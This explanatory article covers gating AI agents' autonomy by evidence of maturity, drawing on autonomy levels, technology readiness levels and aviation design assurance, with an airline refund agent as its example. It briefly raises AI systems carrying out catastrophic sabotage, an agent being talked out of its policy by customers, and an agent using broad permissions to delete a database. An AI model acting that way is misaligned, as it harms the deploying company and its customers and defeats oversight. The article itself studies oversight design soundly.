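# Limiting the autonomy of AI agents by their demonstrated maturity

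## What it means to tie an agent's autonomy to its maturity

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment through tools. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment system. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and move money, and for each job somebody has to decide how much the agent may do before a person looks at the result. Some engineers, researchers and regulators argue that an agent should act without human involvement only as far as tests and experience show it is ready to. Space engineers, aviation authorities and medical device regulators have long worked with rules of this kind, and much of the debate is about which of those rules, if any, apply to agents.

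Grades of automation are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and says the car industry's levels of driving automation later gave regulators a scale to work with. Several scales compete for agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes those that grade autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The adopters that matter most for gating use the scale based on the user's role, whose terms need some care.

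### Capability, agency and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between an agent's capability, agency and autonomy, which people often conflate. Capability is how well the agent performs the tasks that testers set it. Agency is its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. In practice, agency depends mostly on the agent's tools, since an agent without access to a payment system cannot pay anyone. Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement, where the user is the person or agent that makes the initial request.

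Under this definition, autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs in the background, doing large volumes of calculations that nobody checks. It has little agency but more autonomy than an agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level of autonomy below what they could technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a bad repair can corrupt downstream data, so a human supervisor approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. The paper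 leaves a wider evaluation of its framework to future work, so the two cases show that a company can separate capability from permission, but not that ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy. A system that can only return results when called gets the lowest level, which would seem to rule out an unsupervised calculator. Yet they also allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The second position is more sensible, because a calculator can do so little that it is safe to leave alone.

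### Five levels, and an airline's refund agent

An airline's customer-service agent might look up bookings, change them and issue refunds. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service jobs for testing agents, includes a similar agent. Under its airline policy, the agent may cancel a booking if it was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers their reason for cancelling. The booking software does not check these conditions, so if the agent misreads the policy, it can issue a refund that the customer is not owed.

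The policy also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. This guards against cancelling the wrong flight, but it doesn't prevent a refund the airline doesn't owe, because the customer wants the refund. The airline's protection depends on the involvement of an employee who opens each case and hands it to the agent. That employee is therefore the user in Feng and colleagues' sense.

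A customer with travel insurance writes that she is ill, cannot fly on Friday and wants a refund. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. Here the user is the employee, whose role changes with each level as follows.

At L1 the employee is an *operator* and makes all the judgment calls herself. She reads the message, works out what has to happen and asks the agent to do single steps, such as finding the booking, summarizing the insurance terms or sending the refund she has decided on.

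At L2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She might decide herself whether the illness counts under the policy, and leave the agent to retrieve the booking and calculate the amount. Either of them can do any part of the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.

At L3, she is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks her for knowledge or preferences it lacks, such as whether the airline would rather offer this customer a later flight. She can pause the work and ask for changes, but she may be unable to take it over or edit it directly.

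At L4, as an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her consent for an action. The airline can decide in advance which actions need consent, such as every refund above $200. By the time the agent asks her to approve a refund, it has already judged the illness, chosen a refund over a later flight and worked out the amount, so she only has to answer yes or no.

At L5 she is an *observer*. The agent cancels the booking and pays. She can read the log afterwards, and her only control is an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's activity.

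The agent has the same model and the same three abilities throughout. Only the employee's part has changed. (Readers who consult other scales should watch the labels. In the scale based on the agent's role, "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI and not the person.)

Products on the market cover the whole range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on these levels as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Agents that businesses build for their own workflows often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, triggered by events such as a new email or a changed database record. The refund agent would belong to this group. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. They worked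 from public documents and correspondence, so some developers may have evidence they have not shared, but an outsider could not have told from the public record whether these agents had earned their levels.

### Scope, maturity and gates

The autonomy level is one part of an agent's deployment scope, which is everything the agent may do once deployed. The scope also includes the agent's tasks, tools, permissions and the setting it works in. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes permission from autonomy, since an agent may have permission to take part in an action and still need a human to confirm it first.

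A single agent can therefore have different levels for different tasks. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank an agent's possible actions by how hard they are to undo, from reading records, through changes that someone can easily reverse, to final submissions and payments. The airline agent's lookups, booking changes and refunds fall roughly in that order. A lookup alters nothing. The airline can usually reverse a changed booking if it notices in time, but it will struggle to recover a refund from a customer who has spent it. Safin and Balta argue that an agent's freedom from supervision and its power to do lasting damage should limit each other, because people correct fewer of an agent's errors when they supervise it less. The airline might reasonably run lookups at L5, changes at L4 and refunds at L2.

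Whether the airline can give the agent more autonomy depends on the agent's maturity, meaning how far evidence shows that it works dependably in the setting where the airline will use it. Good results at a hotel chain or on a benchmark are weak evidence of how it will handle this airline's fares and customers. A high average score doesn't establish dependability either, because agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy.

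A gate is a decision point at which somebody refuses to widen an agent's scope until the developer or the deploying company has shown specified evidence. For example, an airline might have employees approve every refund for the first 2,000 cases, and announce beforehand that the agent may pay small refunds alone only if no more than four of its proposals broke the policy. An airline that widens the agent's permissions whenever nothing has gone badly wrong for a while has no gate. After an agent passes a gate, the company can still narrow its scope again. Zheng and colleagues note that ExxonMobil could move its data-repair system back to giving advice if operating conditions changed, without reassessing the system's capabilities.

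### Three scales that people confuse

Engineers, safety regulators and agent developers all speak of "levels", and they mean different things by the word.

| Scale | What it grades | Range | Refunds by the airline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness level | How far tests and use have proven a technology | 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in operation) | Rises as the airline gathers results from trials and live cases |
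| Design assurance level | How rigorous development and checking must be, given the worst effect of a failure | E (least) to A (most) | Near the bottom, since a wrong refund costs money and endangers nobody |
| Autonomy level | How little the user takes part | L1 to L5 | Whatever the airline chooses |

A high grade on one of these scales does not imply a high grade on another. A thoroughly proven technology can still work only under close human control, and a careless owner can run a barely tested agent at L5. A gating scheme has to connect the scales by stating how much autonomy an agent may have, given how much proof it has and how much is required for the harm it could cause.

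Most such schemes can be written as one rule. For a given task, let *m* be the maturity that the evidence supports, and let *r*(*h*, *a*) be the maturity needed to run the task at autonomy level *a* when the worst plausible failure does harm *h*. The permitted level is the highest *a* for which *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*). The requirement *r* rises with harm, and it also rises with autonomy because fewer people are in a position to catch a mistake. Two agents with identical records can therefore be permitted different levels if one handles refunds and the other chooses equipment for an oil well. There is no agreed unit for *m*, and the values of *r* depend partly on a judgment about how much harm is tolerable.

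### How gates differ from capability thresholds

The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks work in the opposite direction from maturity gates, because a more capable model calls for more protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table that pairs dangerous abilities with protections. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons calls for filters on its use and precautions against theft. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development as well.

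OpenAI applied the higher threshold in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra's restrictions were tightened because it had become better at breaking into computers, whereas a maturity gate would loosen an agent's restrictions as it became more dependable at a task such as handling refunds.

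An airline could build its refund agent on Astra and face both kinds of rule. OpenAI's protections would limit what anyone could do with the model's hacking skills, but they would give the airline no reason to believe the agent reads the cancellation policy correctly.

The two are not always distinct. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on a system's use and scope as well as its ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. For these systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Feng and colleagues also criticize companies for using a model's success at certain tasks without human help as a pass-or-fail measure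 of risk. Under such a measure, an agent that can earn money entirely alone may count as more dangerous than one that needs its user to click "approve" once, although any user willing to click gets much the same result.

### The main views

People who accept that evidence should limit autonomy disagree about what to grade and who should grade it. One view, taken from the readiness levels of space engineering, is to grade the technology and set its autonomy to match. The airline agent would then issue refunds alone only once it had proven itself in operation. Those who look to aviation would base the amount of proof required on the worst harm a wrong refund could do, so refunds might not need much. Approval could also come in stages, as with medical devices, starting with small sums or a few routes and expanding as results come in. Others want rules made for agents, such as autonomy certificates,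 in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Some reject gating by levels, either because they think nobody should build fully autonomous agents, whatever the evidence, or because they doubt that a single grade can describe what an agent may safely do.

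## Readiness levels and the view that autonomy should follow technical maturity

Some people who want to limit AI agents would tie their autonomy to the technology readiness levels (TRLs) used in space engineering. The idea is not yet well defined, and the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, has proposed determining whether "autonomy readiness levels" are warranted. NASA developed a first version of the TRL scale in the 1970s and settled on nine levels in the 1990s, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022).

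### Nine levels and three settings

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and gives its exit criteria, the evidence needed to complete it. For level 1, the evidence is a peer-reviewed publication. The table below shortens the definitions and applies them to the airline's refund agent.

| TRL | What the evidence shows | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers report the basic principles | Studies show that language models can apply written rules |
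| 2 | Somebody proposes a use | The airline outlines an agent that checks claims against its policy |
| 3 | Tests confirm the key functions separately | A model sorts a few dozen invented claims correctly |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | The model reads claims and looks up bookings in a dummy database |
| 5 | The parts work together in a relevant environment | The same parts handle old customer messages and realistic bookings |
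| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A full agent serves simulated customers on a copy of the booking system |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | A pilot version handles some real claims |
| 8 | The final system passes its tests under expected conditions | The finished agent passes every test on the airline's own systems |
| 9 | The final system succeeds in real use | The agent handles real claims month after month |

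In a laboratory, engineers choose the inputs and connect the parts however they can. A relevant environment imitates the conditions that matter in use. For a refund agent, these might include rambling messages and bookings with several passengers. An operational environment is the real aircraft, spacecraft or airline.

The thing under test also has to become more like the final product. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the example of an aircraft radio. At TRL 5 the radio is hand-wired parts on a sheet of plywood. At TRL 7 it sits in a case close to the final design and works aboard a substitute aircraft. It reaches TRL 8 in the cockpit of the intended aircraft, alongside the equipment it has to work with, and TRL 9 after several successful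 test missions.

An assessor begins by listing a system's critical technologies. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the US Defense Department counts a technology as critical if the system depends on it and it is new, is used in a new way or poses a major technical risk. The assessor then compares the evidence for each technology with the criteria for each level: what it did, how closely the tested version resembled the final product, and where the test took place. The result depends heavily on which technologies the assessor lists. An assessor who graded the airline's payment software, which has worked for years, would report a 9, even though the model's reading of the refund policy is untested.

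Even NASA has had trouble applying the scale consistently. In a presentation on its assessments, NASA (2023) acknowledged that its definitions had been unclear. Its working groups spent several years on the problem before publishing a best-practice guide.

### The evidence from 23 technologies

The strongest evidence for readiness levels comes from GAO's 1999 study. The auditors examined 23 technologies that companies or the military had built into new products. Nineteen came from five weapon programs, only some of which had run into trouble. The other four came from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The auditors asked each technology's managers what TRL it had reached when it entered the product, then compared the answers with how the products turned out. They had cost and schedule results for four products.

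| Product | TRLs of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, an anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The anti-tank weapon was supposed to find vehicles by their sound. When the Army launched the program, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype until more than six years later.

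Four products are a small sample, and the managers graded their technologies in hindsight, so those whose projects had gone badly may have remembered the technology as less ready than it seemed at the time. GAO also chose companies with a reputation for success, and noted that changes to the Comanche's funding and scope had added to its costs. A comparison within the Comanche program is more persuasive, because the technologies had the same customer and budget. The rotor and engine entered at TRL 5 and caused few problems. The infrared sensor and the integrated electronics entered at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had got past TRL 5.

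The study measured money and time. The auditors cited an industry estimate that solving a technical problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterwards. The financial case for waiting is weaker for software, because an airline can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon. The airline's reason to wait is that the agent might do harm before anyone notices the instructions need rewriting.

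The scale also helped only where someone could act on the grade. Ford's Jaguar team had the authority to refuse a technology, and rejected a night-vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much. When the weapon ejection system planned for its new submarine failed to mature, the Navy used an existing one instead. The Comanche's managers had to include the advanced sensors because the helicopter's requirements were fixed. For an agent, the equivalent of relaxing a requirement is narrowing its deployment scope, such as letting it handle only the simplest claims.

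### Readiness levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts the scale to software that learns from data. The paper predates the current generation of agents, and others have since written readiness levels for business agents, but several of its rules remain useful.

The levels run from 0, for pure theory, to 9, for a deployed system that its owners monitor. Each level ends in a review, and the panel grows as the stakes rise. At level 0 the head of the research team decides alone. Engineers join at level 3, and at level 8 a panel representing all stakeholders checks each requirement before deciding whether to deploy. A whole system is assigned the level of its least mature part.

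The team records its evidence on a "TRL card". One example describes a tool for analyzing images of brain tissue, which had reached level 4 and identified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy. According to the card, these results assume images from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a human expert must take part, and nobody had validated the tool for other diseases. The card thus records the tool's maturity, its operational domain (the conditions for which the evidence holds) and a limit on its autonomy.

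Lavin and colleagues also expect technologies to move down the scale, and they call these planned returns "switchbacks". A promising method may go back for more research, and any change to a component of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7 (where engineers test how the parts work together) or lower. Suppose an airline built its agent on another company's model. If that company updated the model, the airline's evidence would still be about the old one, so the agent would lose its level 9 even if the airline had changed nothing.

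Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, added conditions that a system could fail however thoroughly its makers had finished it. Their AI Readiness Level framework, written for national security, sets minimum standards on five criteria. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, explain them as follows:

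- **Alignment:** the system keeps to the goals and limits that its commanders set, including in unfamiliar situations.
- **Justified confidence:** test results from varied and difficult conditions support the trust that people place in it.
- **Governance:** the organization keeps track of versions, monitors the system, holds someone accountable and can switch it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions that the system will meet.
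- **Human readiness:** users know what the system does badly and have practiced working with it.

Browne and colleagues applied the framework to hypothetical systems and found that those with high TRLs often scored poorly on it. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) report in *RAIL* that the case studies included commercially mature systems at TRL 9 that scored as low as 1 on the AI scale. Since the systems were hypothetical, the scores show that the two scales can diverge but not how often they do for real products.

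### Two grades for the refund agent

Suppose the airline has run its refund agent at L4 for a year, with an employee approving or rejecting every refund. Customers get their money faster and complaints are rare. The agent is in its final form and works with real customers, so it has reached TRL 9 on the plain scale.

The airline's agent does much worse on the five criteria. The airline judged it by complaints, but customers who receive a refund they were not owed do not complain, so the airline has little justified confidence. No storm grounded the whole fleet that year, which leaves a gap in the data for the kind of week when the agent would be busiest. Nobody has tested whether the agent follows the policy when a customer pleads or invents an illness, so its alignment is unknown. Governance is stronger, since the airline logs every payment and can stop the agent at once. The employees'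 readiness depends on whether anyone has told them which mistakes to look for.

Browne and Bailey would treat a shortfall on any one criterion as an unaddressed risk. They would sometimes let an organization with an urgent need deploy the system anyway, if it knew about the shortfall and took steps to limit the damage. The airline has no urgent need to remove its employees, so the agent should stay at L4 or below.

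Vasquez and colleagues offer a way to turn such judgments into a number. They have their own nine-level scale, which is confusingly also called the AI Readiness Level, and they calculate the grade as

AIRL = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level that the evidence of use supports. The six values of *c* are caps for weaknesses in areas such as data quality, legality and task definition. Each cap is 9 if the assessor finds no weakness, and 6 or 4 if the documents reveal one. The last term, ρ, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise.

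If the airline does not monitor the agent's performance for decline, ℓ is 8. Suppose the airline's report also admits that almost none of the test claims came from mass cancellations. In a similar case, Vasquez and colleagues' method capped a tomato-detection project at 4 after its author had acknowledged that the test data were unbalanced. With the same cap, and leaving regulation aside, the refund agent scores min(8, 4) = 4, five levels below its TRL.

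The method applies a cap only when the documents mention a weakness, because the language models that do the grading otherwise tend to invent weaknesses. This makes the method awkward to use as a gate, since an airline that left the missing storm claims out of its report would keep its rating of 8. Browne and Bailey's approach is better suited to gating because the developer has to produce evidence on every criterion and gains nothing by leaving something out.

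### Trust as a second scale

A more basic problem with using the agent's TRL 9 to justify a move to L5 is that employees checked every refund during the year, so the airline has proven only that the agent works well with those checks. Removing the employees changes the system, and if they count as one of its components, then under Lavin and colleagues' rule, it would return to level 7.

Hobbs and colleagues, who worked with the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, address this transfer of authority. They argue that earlier TRLs assumed a human controller, and that a machine given control does not gain that person's values or knowledge of the context. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels therefore have two scales of nine levels. One grades the technology, including how well tests have shown that it behaves correctly and how well operators can work with it.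 The other grades trust, based on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At the lowest levels this need only be the designer. Higher levels require the same of testers, then of operators in increasingly realistic and varied conditions, and at level 9 of the whole community of operators.

When people's trust in a system doesn't match its maturity, they either rely on an immature system where it works badly or leave a useful, mature one switched off. Pilots, for instance, have turned off alarm systems that raised too many false alarms.

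Trust alone is a poor basis for granting autonomy, since employees may be comfortable with an agent that regularly overpays. Hobbs and colleagues accept that trust and trustworthiness differ, but their account of how operators can gather evidence safely is more useful for gating. One method is to let the system decide what it would do but stop it before it acts. NASA introduced AEGIS, software that helps Mars rovers choose targets to study, in this way, letting it plan more and more of an activity before letting it carry one out. In another method, a real satellite practices docking with a simulated partner, so it cannot hit anything.

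The airline could do something similar by having employees decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's proposals, then comparing their decisions with those proposals. That would give it an error rate for the agent alone, which a year of approvals cannot provide if employees tend to accept whatever the agent suggests.

### Objections and replies

A TRL describes how finished a technology is in the setting where people tested it. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Machines usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so engineers can learn a lot about a radio from several missions. But a program that recognizes targets may work perfectly in clear weather and fail in fog, which a demonstration on a clear day would not reveal.

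Assessors can also disregard how narrow a test was. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade ten graduate theses on a version of the TRL scale adapted to AI. The model put six of them at TRL 7, including one whose algorithm had reconstructed only one object with a real camera, a limitation the model's assessment mentioned. There were no expert grades for comparison, but it seems unlikely that most of these student projects were working prototypes in real use.

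The nine definitions also leave out the harm a technology could cause if it fails, so a film recommender and a controller for a chemical plant can both be at TRL 9. A TRL could supply the maturity *m* in the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*), but it does not help to set the requirement *r*.

Finally, organizations often start projects before the technology is mature enough by this scale. In 1999 GAO recommended that the Defense Department require roughly TRL 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon, and the department generally agreed. In July 2026 GAO examined programs on a rapid route meant to deliver within five years. Of the 40 that had joined since 2018, 18 had begun with technologies at TRL 6 or lower, and some at 3 or 4. The policy for this route never clearly required mature technology, so nobody had waived a requirement. Eleven programs had not identified their critical technologies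 when they started, so they had nothing to rate on the scale. Companies that sell agents also have commercial reasons to start early.

Defenders of readiness levels can reasonably reply to this last objection that the findings show what happens without a binding gate. GAO responded by recommending such a gate, under which programs would start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department again agreed. The auditors contrast the struggling programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started at TRL 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. The comparison favors their case, since the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972, but using proven technology is what they recommend.

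Defenders can also treat the levels as flexible. GAO said in 1999 that a program with plenty of time and money might accept a lower level, while one that depended entirely on a single technology might need a higher one. Managers who know that a technology falls short of the required level can wait, lower the product's requirements or accept the risk openly.

The objection about settings is also manageable if every grade is listed with the conditions it applies to, as on Lavin and colleagues' cards. Vasquez and colleagues grade a system according to how broad its makers' claims are. With the same evidence, an airline that claimed only that its agent could cancel bookings made within the last 24 hours might earn a higher grade than one that claimed its agent could handle any refund. Conditions that nobody foresaw would remain a problem, as Browne and Bailey concede, and an airline would have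 to rely on monitoring for those.

Harm is harder to fit into a readiness scale. Browne and Bailey would assess a logistics system lightly and an autonomous weapon in full, and they note that a 5% error rate may be tolerable in a system that gives advice but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on a judgment about harm that comes from outside the scale.

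## Design assurance levels and the view that proof should grow with possible harm

Aviation engineers start by judging possible harm, which readiness levels leave out. They set the design assurance level (DAL) of each aircraft part according to the worst effect its failure could have. The levels run from E, which requires the least rigorous development and checking, to A, which requires the most. A company that treated AI agents the same way could use a lightly tested agent for harmless jobs, but it would need much more evidence before letting one do anything dangerous.

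### From a failure to a level

Two industry standards describe most of the method. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers their software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the pilots when they approach one. Engineers would assess it as follows:

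1. They list the system's functions. Here the main one is to warn the pilots before they enter a prohibited area.
2. They work out how each function could fail and classify the worst plausible effect. The alert might stay silent or malfunction. Both failures count as minor, because the pilots are watching for signs themselves and the alert is a backup.
3. They set a tolerable failure rate, which for a minor failure is one in 1,000 flight hours.
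4. They assign a level. A minor failure corresponds to level D.
5. The developers meet the objectives for that level. DO-178C has 26 for level D, and for two of them the person who checks the work must not be its author.

The full scale is below, with rates per flight hour.

| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate | Level | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
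| Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

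Level C has more than twice as many objectives as level D. The levels above C add only a few objectives, but they require many more independent checks.

Some of the work also gets harder at higher levels. Suppose a programmer writes the airline's refund policy as a single statement that allows a refund if any of its four conditions holds. Level C requires tests that run every statement, so one test is enough. Level B requires tests of both outcomes, so the programmer needs one claim that the program allows and one that it refuses. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes five tests, one with a claim that meets none of the conditions and four with claims that each meet a different one.

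The failure rates apply to hardware. Pai explains that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct developers' mistakes. Level A software therefore comes with evidence that its developers completed the longest list of checks, rather than a measured rate of one failure in a billion hours, which no test could run long enough to show.

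The classification in step 2 determines how much proof engineers ask for in every later step. If they are too optimistic in classifying a failure, they will ask for too little. Boeing was too optimistic about the 737 MAX when it assumed that pilots would correct a fault in its flight-control software within seconds.

### What a failure rate means for a learned model

Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a failure rate for components that use machine learning, and shows how to derive the failure rate. For the warning system, Pai starts by allowing missed signs on 4 flights in 10,000. An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 in 10,000 signs. The camera supplies 12 images of a sign while there is still time to stop, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

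A simplified calculation shows how accurate the network must be. Let *p* be the chance that it misses the sign in one image, and suppose that its errors are independent and that one detection is enough. The system then misses the sign only if the network fails 12 times in a row. This means *p*¹² must be at most 0.0002, so *p* can be as high as 0.49. If the system requires six detections, to avoid false alarms, *p* can be only about 0.12. An ordinary image classifier seems able to meet either target.

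The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. In fog, the network might miss the same sign in all 12 images. Pai also notes that a network that has stopped learning makes systematic errors, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models can vary their answers, but a refund agent that misreads an insurance clause for one customer will probably misread it for many others with the same policy.

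The example also shows that harm depends on autonomy. Pai's system could brake the aircraft by itself, but the analysis leaves this function out and treats the system mainly as an aid to the pilots. If engineers relied on it to brake, they would have to reclassify its failures, which might no longer be "minor". So in the rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*), raising the autonomy level *a* can also raise the harm *h*.

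### EASA's two scales and its limit on critical uses

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, grades AI on a scale of authority as well as a scale of harm. Its March 2024 concept paper, which offers guidance and has no legal force, describes three AI levels, each with two parts:

- **Level 1:** a person makes every decision and carries out every action. The AI improves what the person perceives (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B).
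- **Level 2:** the AI can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The two cooperate (2A) or collaborate more closely as a team (2B).
- **Level 3:** the AI has full authority. A person monitors it remotely (3A) or takes no part (3B).

Feng and colleagues' L5, where the user keeps only an emergency switch, would fall under Level 3. Their L4 has no exact equivalent, because an approver sees only the actions that need consent.

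An AI system also receives an assurance level, and the two grades together determine which of EASA's objectives it must meet. The grades can differ widely. For example, a collision-avoidance system that only advises the pilot has little authority, but bad advice could cause a collision.

EASA said it would at first accept no AI components at level A or B if they learn from labeled examples, and would accept those that learn from unlabeled data only at level D. It explained that the industry had little operational experience with the guidance, and that nobody had yet worked out how to show that a component meets some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promised to revisit these limits as experience grew.

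The limit works as a maturity gate because EASA refuses the most dangerous uses until the evidence improves. It is vaguer than the airline's gate of 2,000 supervised refunds, since EASA did not say how much experience would be enough. The limit also prevents anyone from gaining experience at levels A and B, and a good record in less critical uses may not carry over to them.

It is less clear whether EASA's later drafts keep the limit. In November 2025, the agency responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI for later.

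In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, extending it to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, says that the draft allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, only under strict limits on criticality. This secondhand account suggests that criticality still restricts the use of at least those models, but it does not settle whether the cutoff is still between assurance levels B and C.

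Two other changes that mefby describes would make the gate easier to pass. Developers could gather experience through "shadow operations", which might ease the difficulty with levels A and B. The draft would also let an AI system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one grade lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This responds to a weakness in the method, which counts the harm a system could do by failing but not the accidents it prevents. For example, an alert that misses a few signs is still better for distracted pilots than no alert.

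The aviation industry's own draft standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, sets a similar limit. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019. According to their presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers cannot use the draft for components above level C. The draft covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For air traffic software, which is graded on separate scales, it would allow components one grade more critical than EASA's 2024 limit did.

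SAE's first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE had aimed to publish the standard by the end of 2025, but its WG-114 page now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

### Levels for the refund agent

Aviation's scale covers only effects on flight safety, so every tool the refund agent uses would be at level E, for which DO-178C requires no proof. To use the method, the airline needs its own scale of harm. It might reserve A for losses that could bankrupt it, B for large losses it could not recover, C for serious harm to a customer, D for small losses and E for mistakes that hardly matter.

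It could then decide how much evidence each level requires. Suppose its tests so far are good enough for level D. Following EASA's example, it might let the agent act alone at D and E, require an employee's approval at C, leave the decision to an employee at B, and keep the agent out of anything at A.

| Tool | Worst plausible failure | Level | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | Shows a customer's travel plans to a stranger | C | Employee approves each lookup (L4) |
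| Rebook | Gives up a customer's seat on the last flight before a holiday | C | Employee approves each change (L4) |
| Refund | Pays thousands of invalid claims after a storm | B | Employee decides; the agent finds the booking and calculates the amount (L2) |

Listing the possible failures shows that lookups could leak private information, which nobody can take back, even though Safin and Balta's ranking by how hard an action is to undo would make them the safest of the three because they alter nothing. Approving every lookup would be tedious, so the airline would do better to change the booking system so that the agent sees only the logged-in customer's records. The worst remaining failure would be a wrong answer about the customer's own trip, which is level D, so the agent could do lookups alone at L5.

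The airline has to consider repeated errors when it classifies refunds. One invalid refund is a small loss, but an agent with a systematic misunderstanding could keep issuing them all night. If the airline considered only the loss from a single refund, it would assign refunds to level D and overlook the total loss from repeated errors.

The method is harder to apply to agents with open-ended tools. Engineers can list what a booking tool does, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs has no fixed list of functions. The safest approach is to base the level on the worst thing the agent's permissions allow, whatever its developers intend. If it can delete the customer database, the airline should assume that it might and set the level accordingly.

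### The specification problem

Even with the right assurance level, an airline may be unable to meet the objectives. DO-178C depends on developers being able to state what software should do before they build it. They divide each requirement into more detailed ones, then link those to lines of code and to tests. Engineers can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that no code fulfills and code that serves no requirement. Zietsman notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works.

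Machine learning breaks these links. As SAE International and EUROCAE point out, a machine produces the detailed design during training, and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the system is for. The five level A tests of the refund program worked because its four conditions were in one line of code. A language model that applies the same policy has no such line, so it could judge all five claims correctly and then get a sixth wrong because the customer worded it differently.

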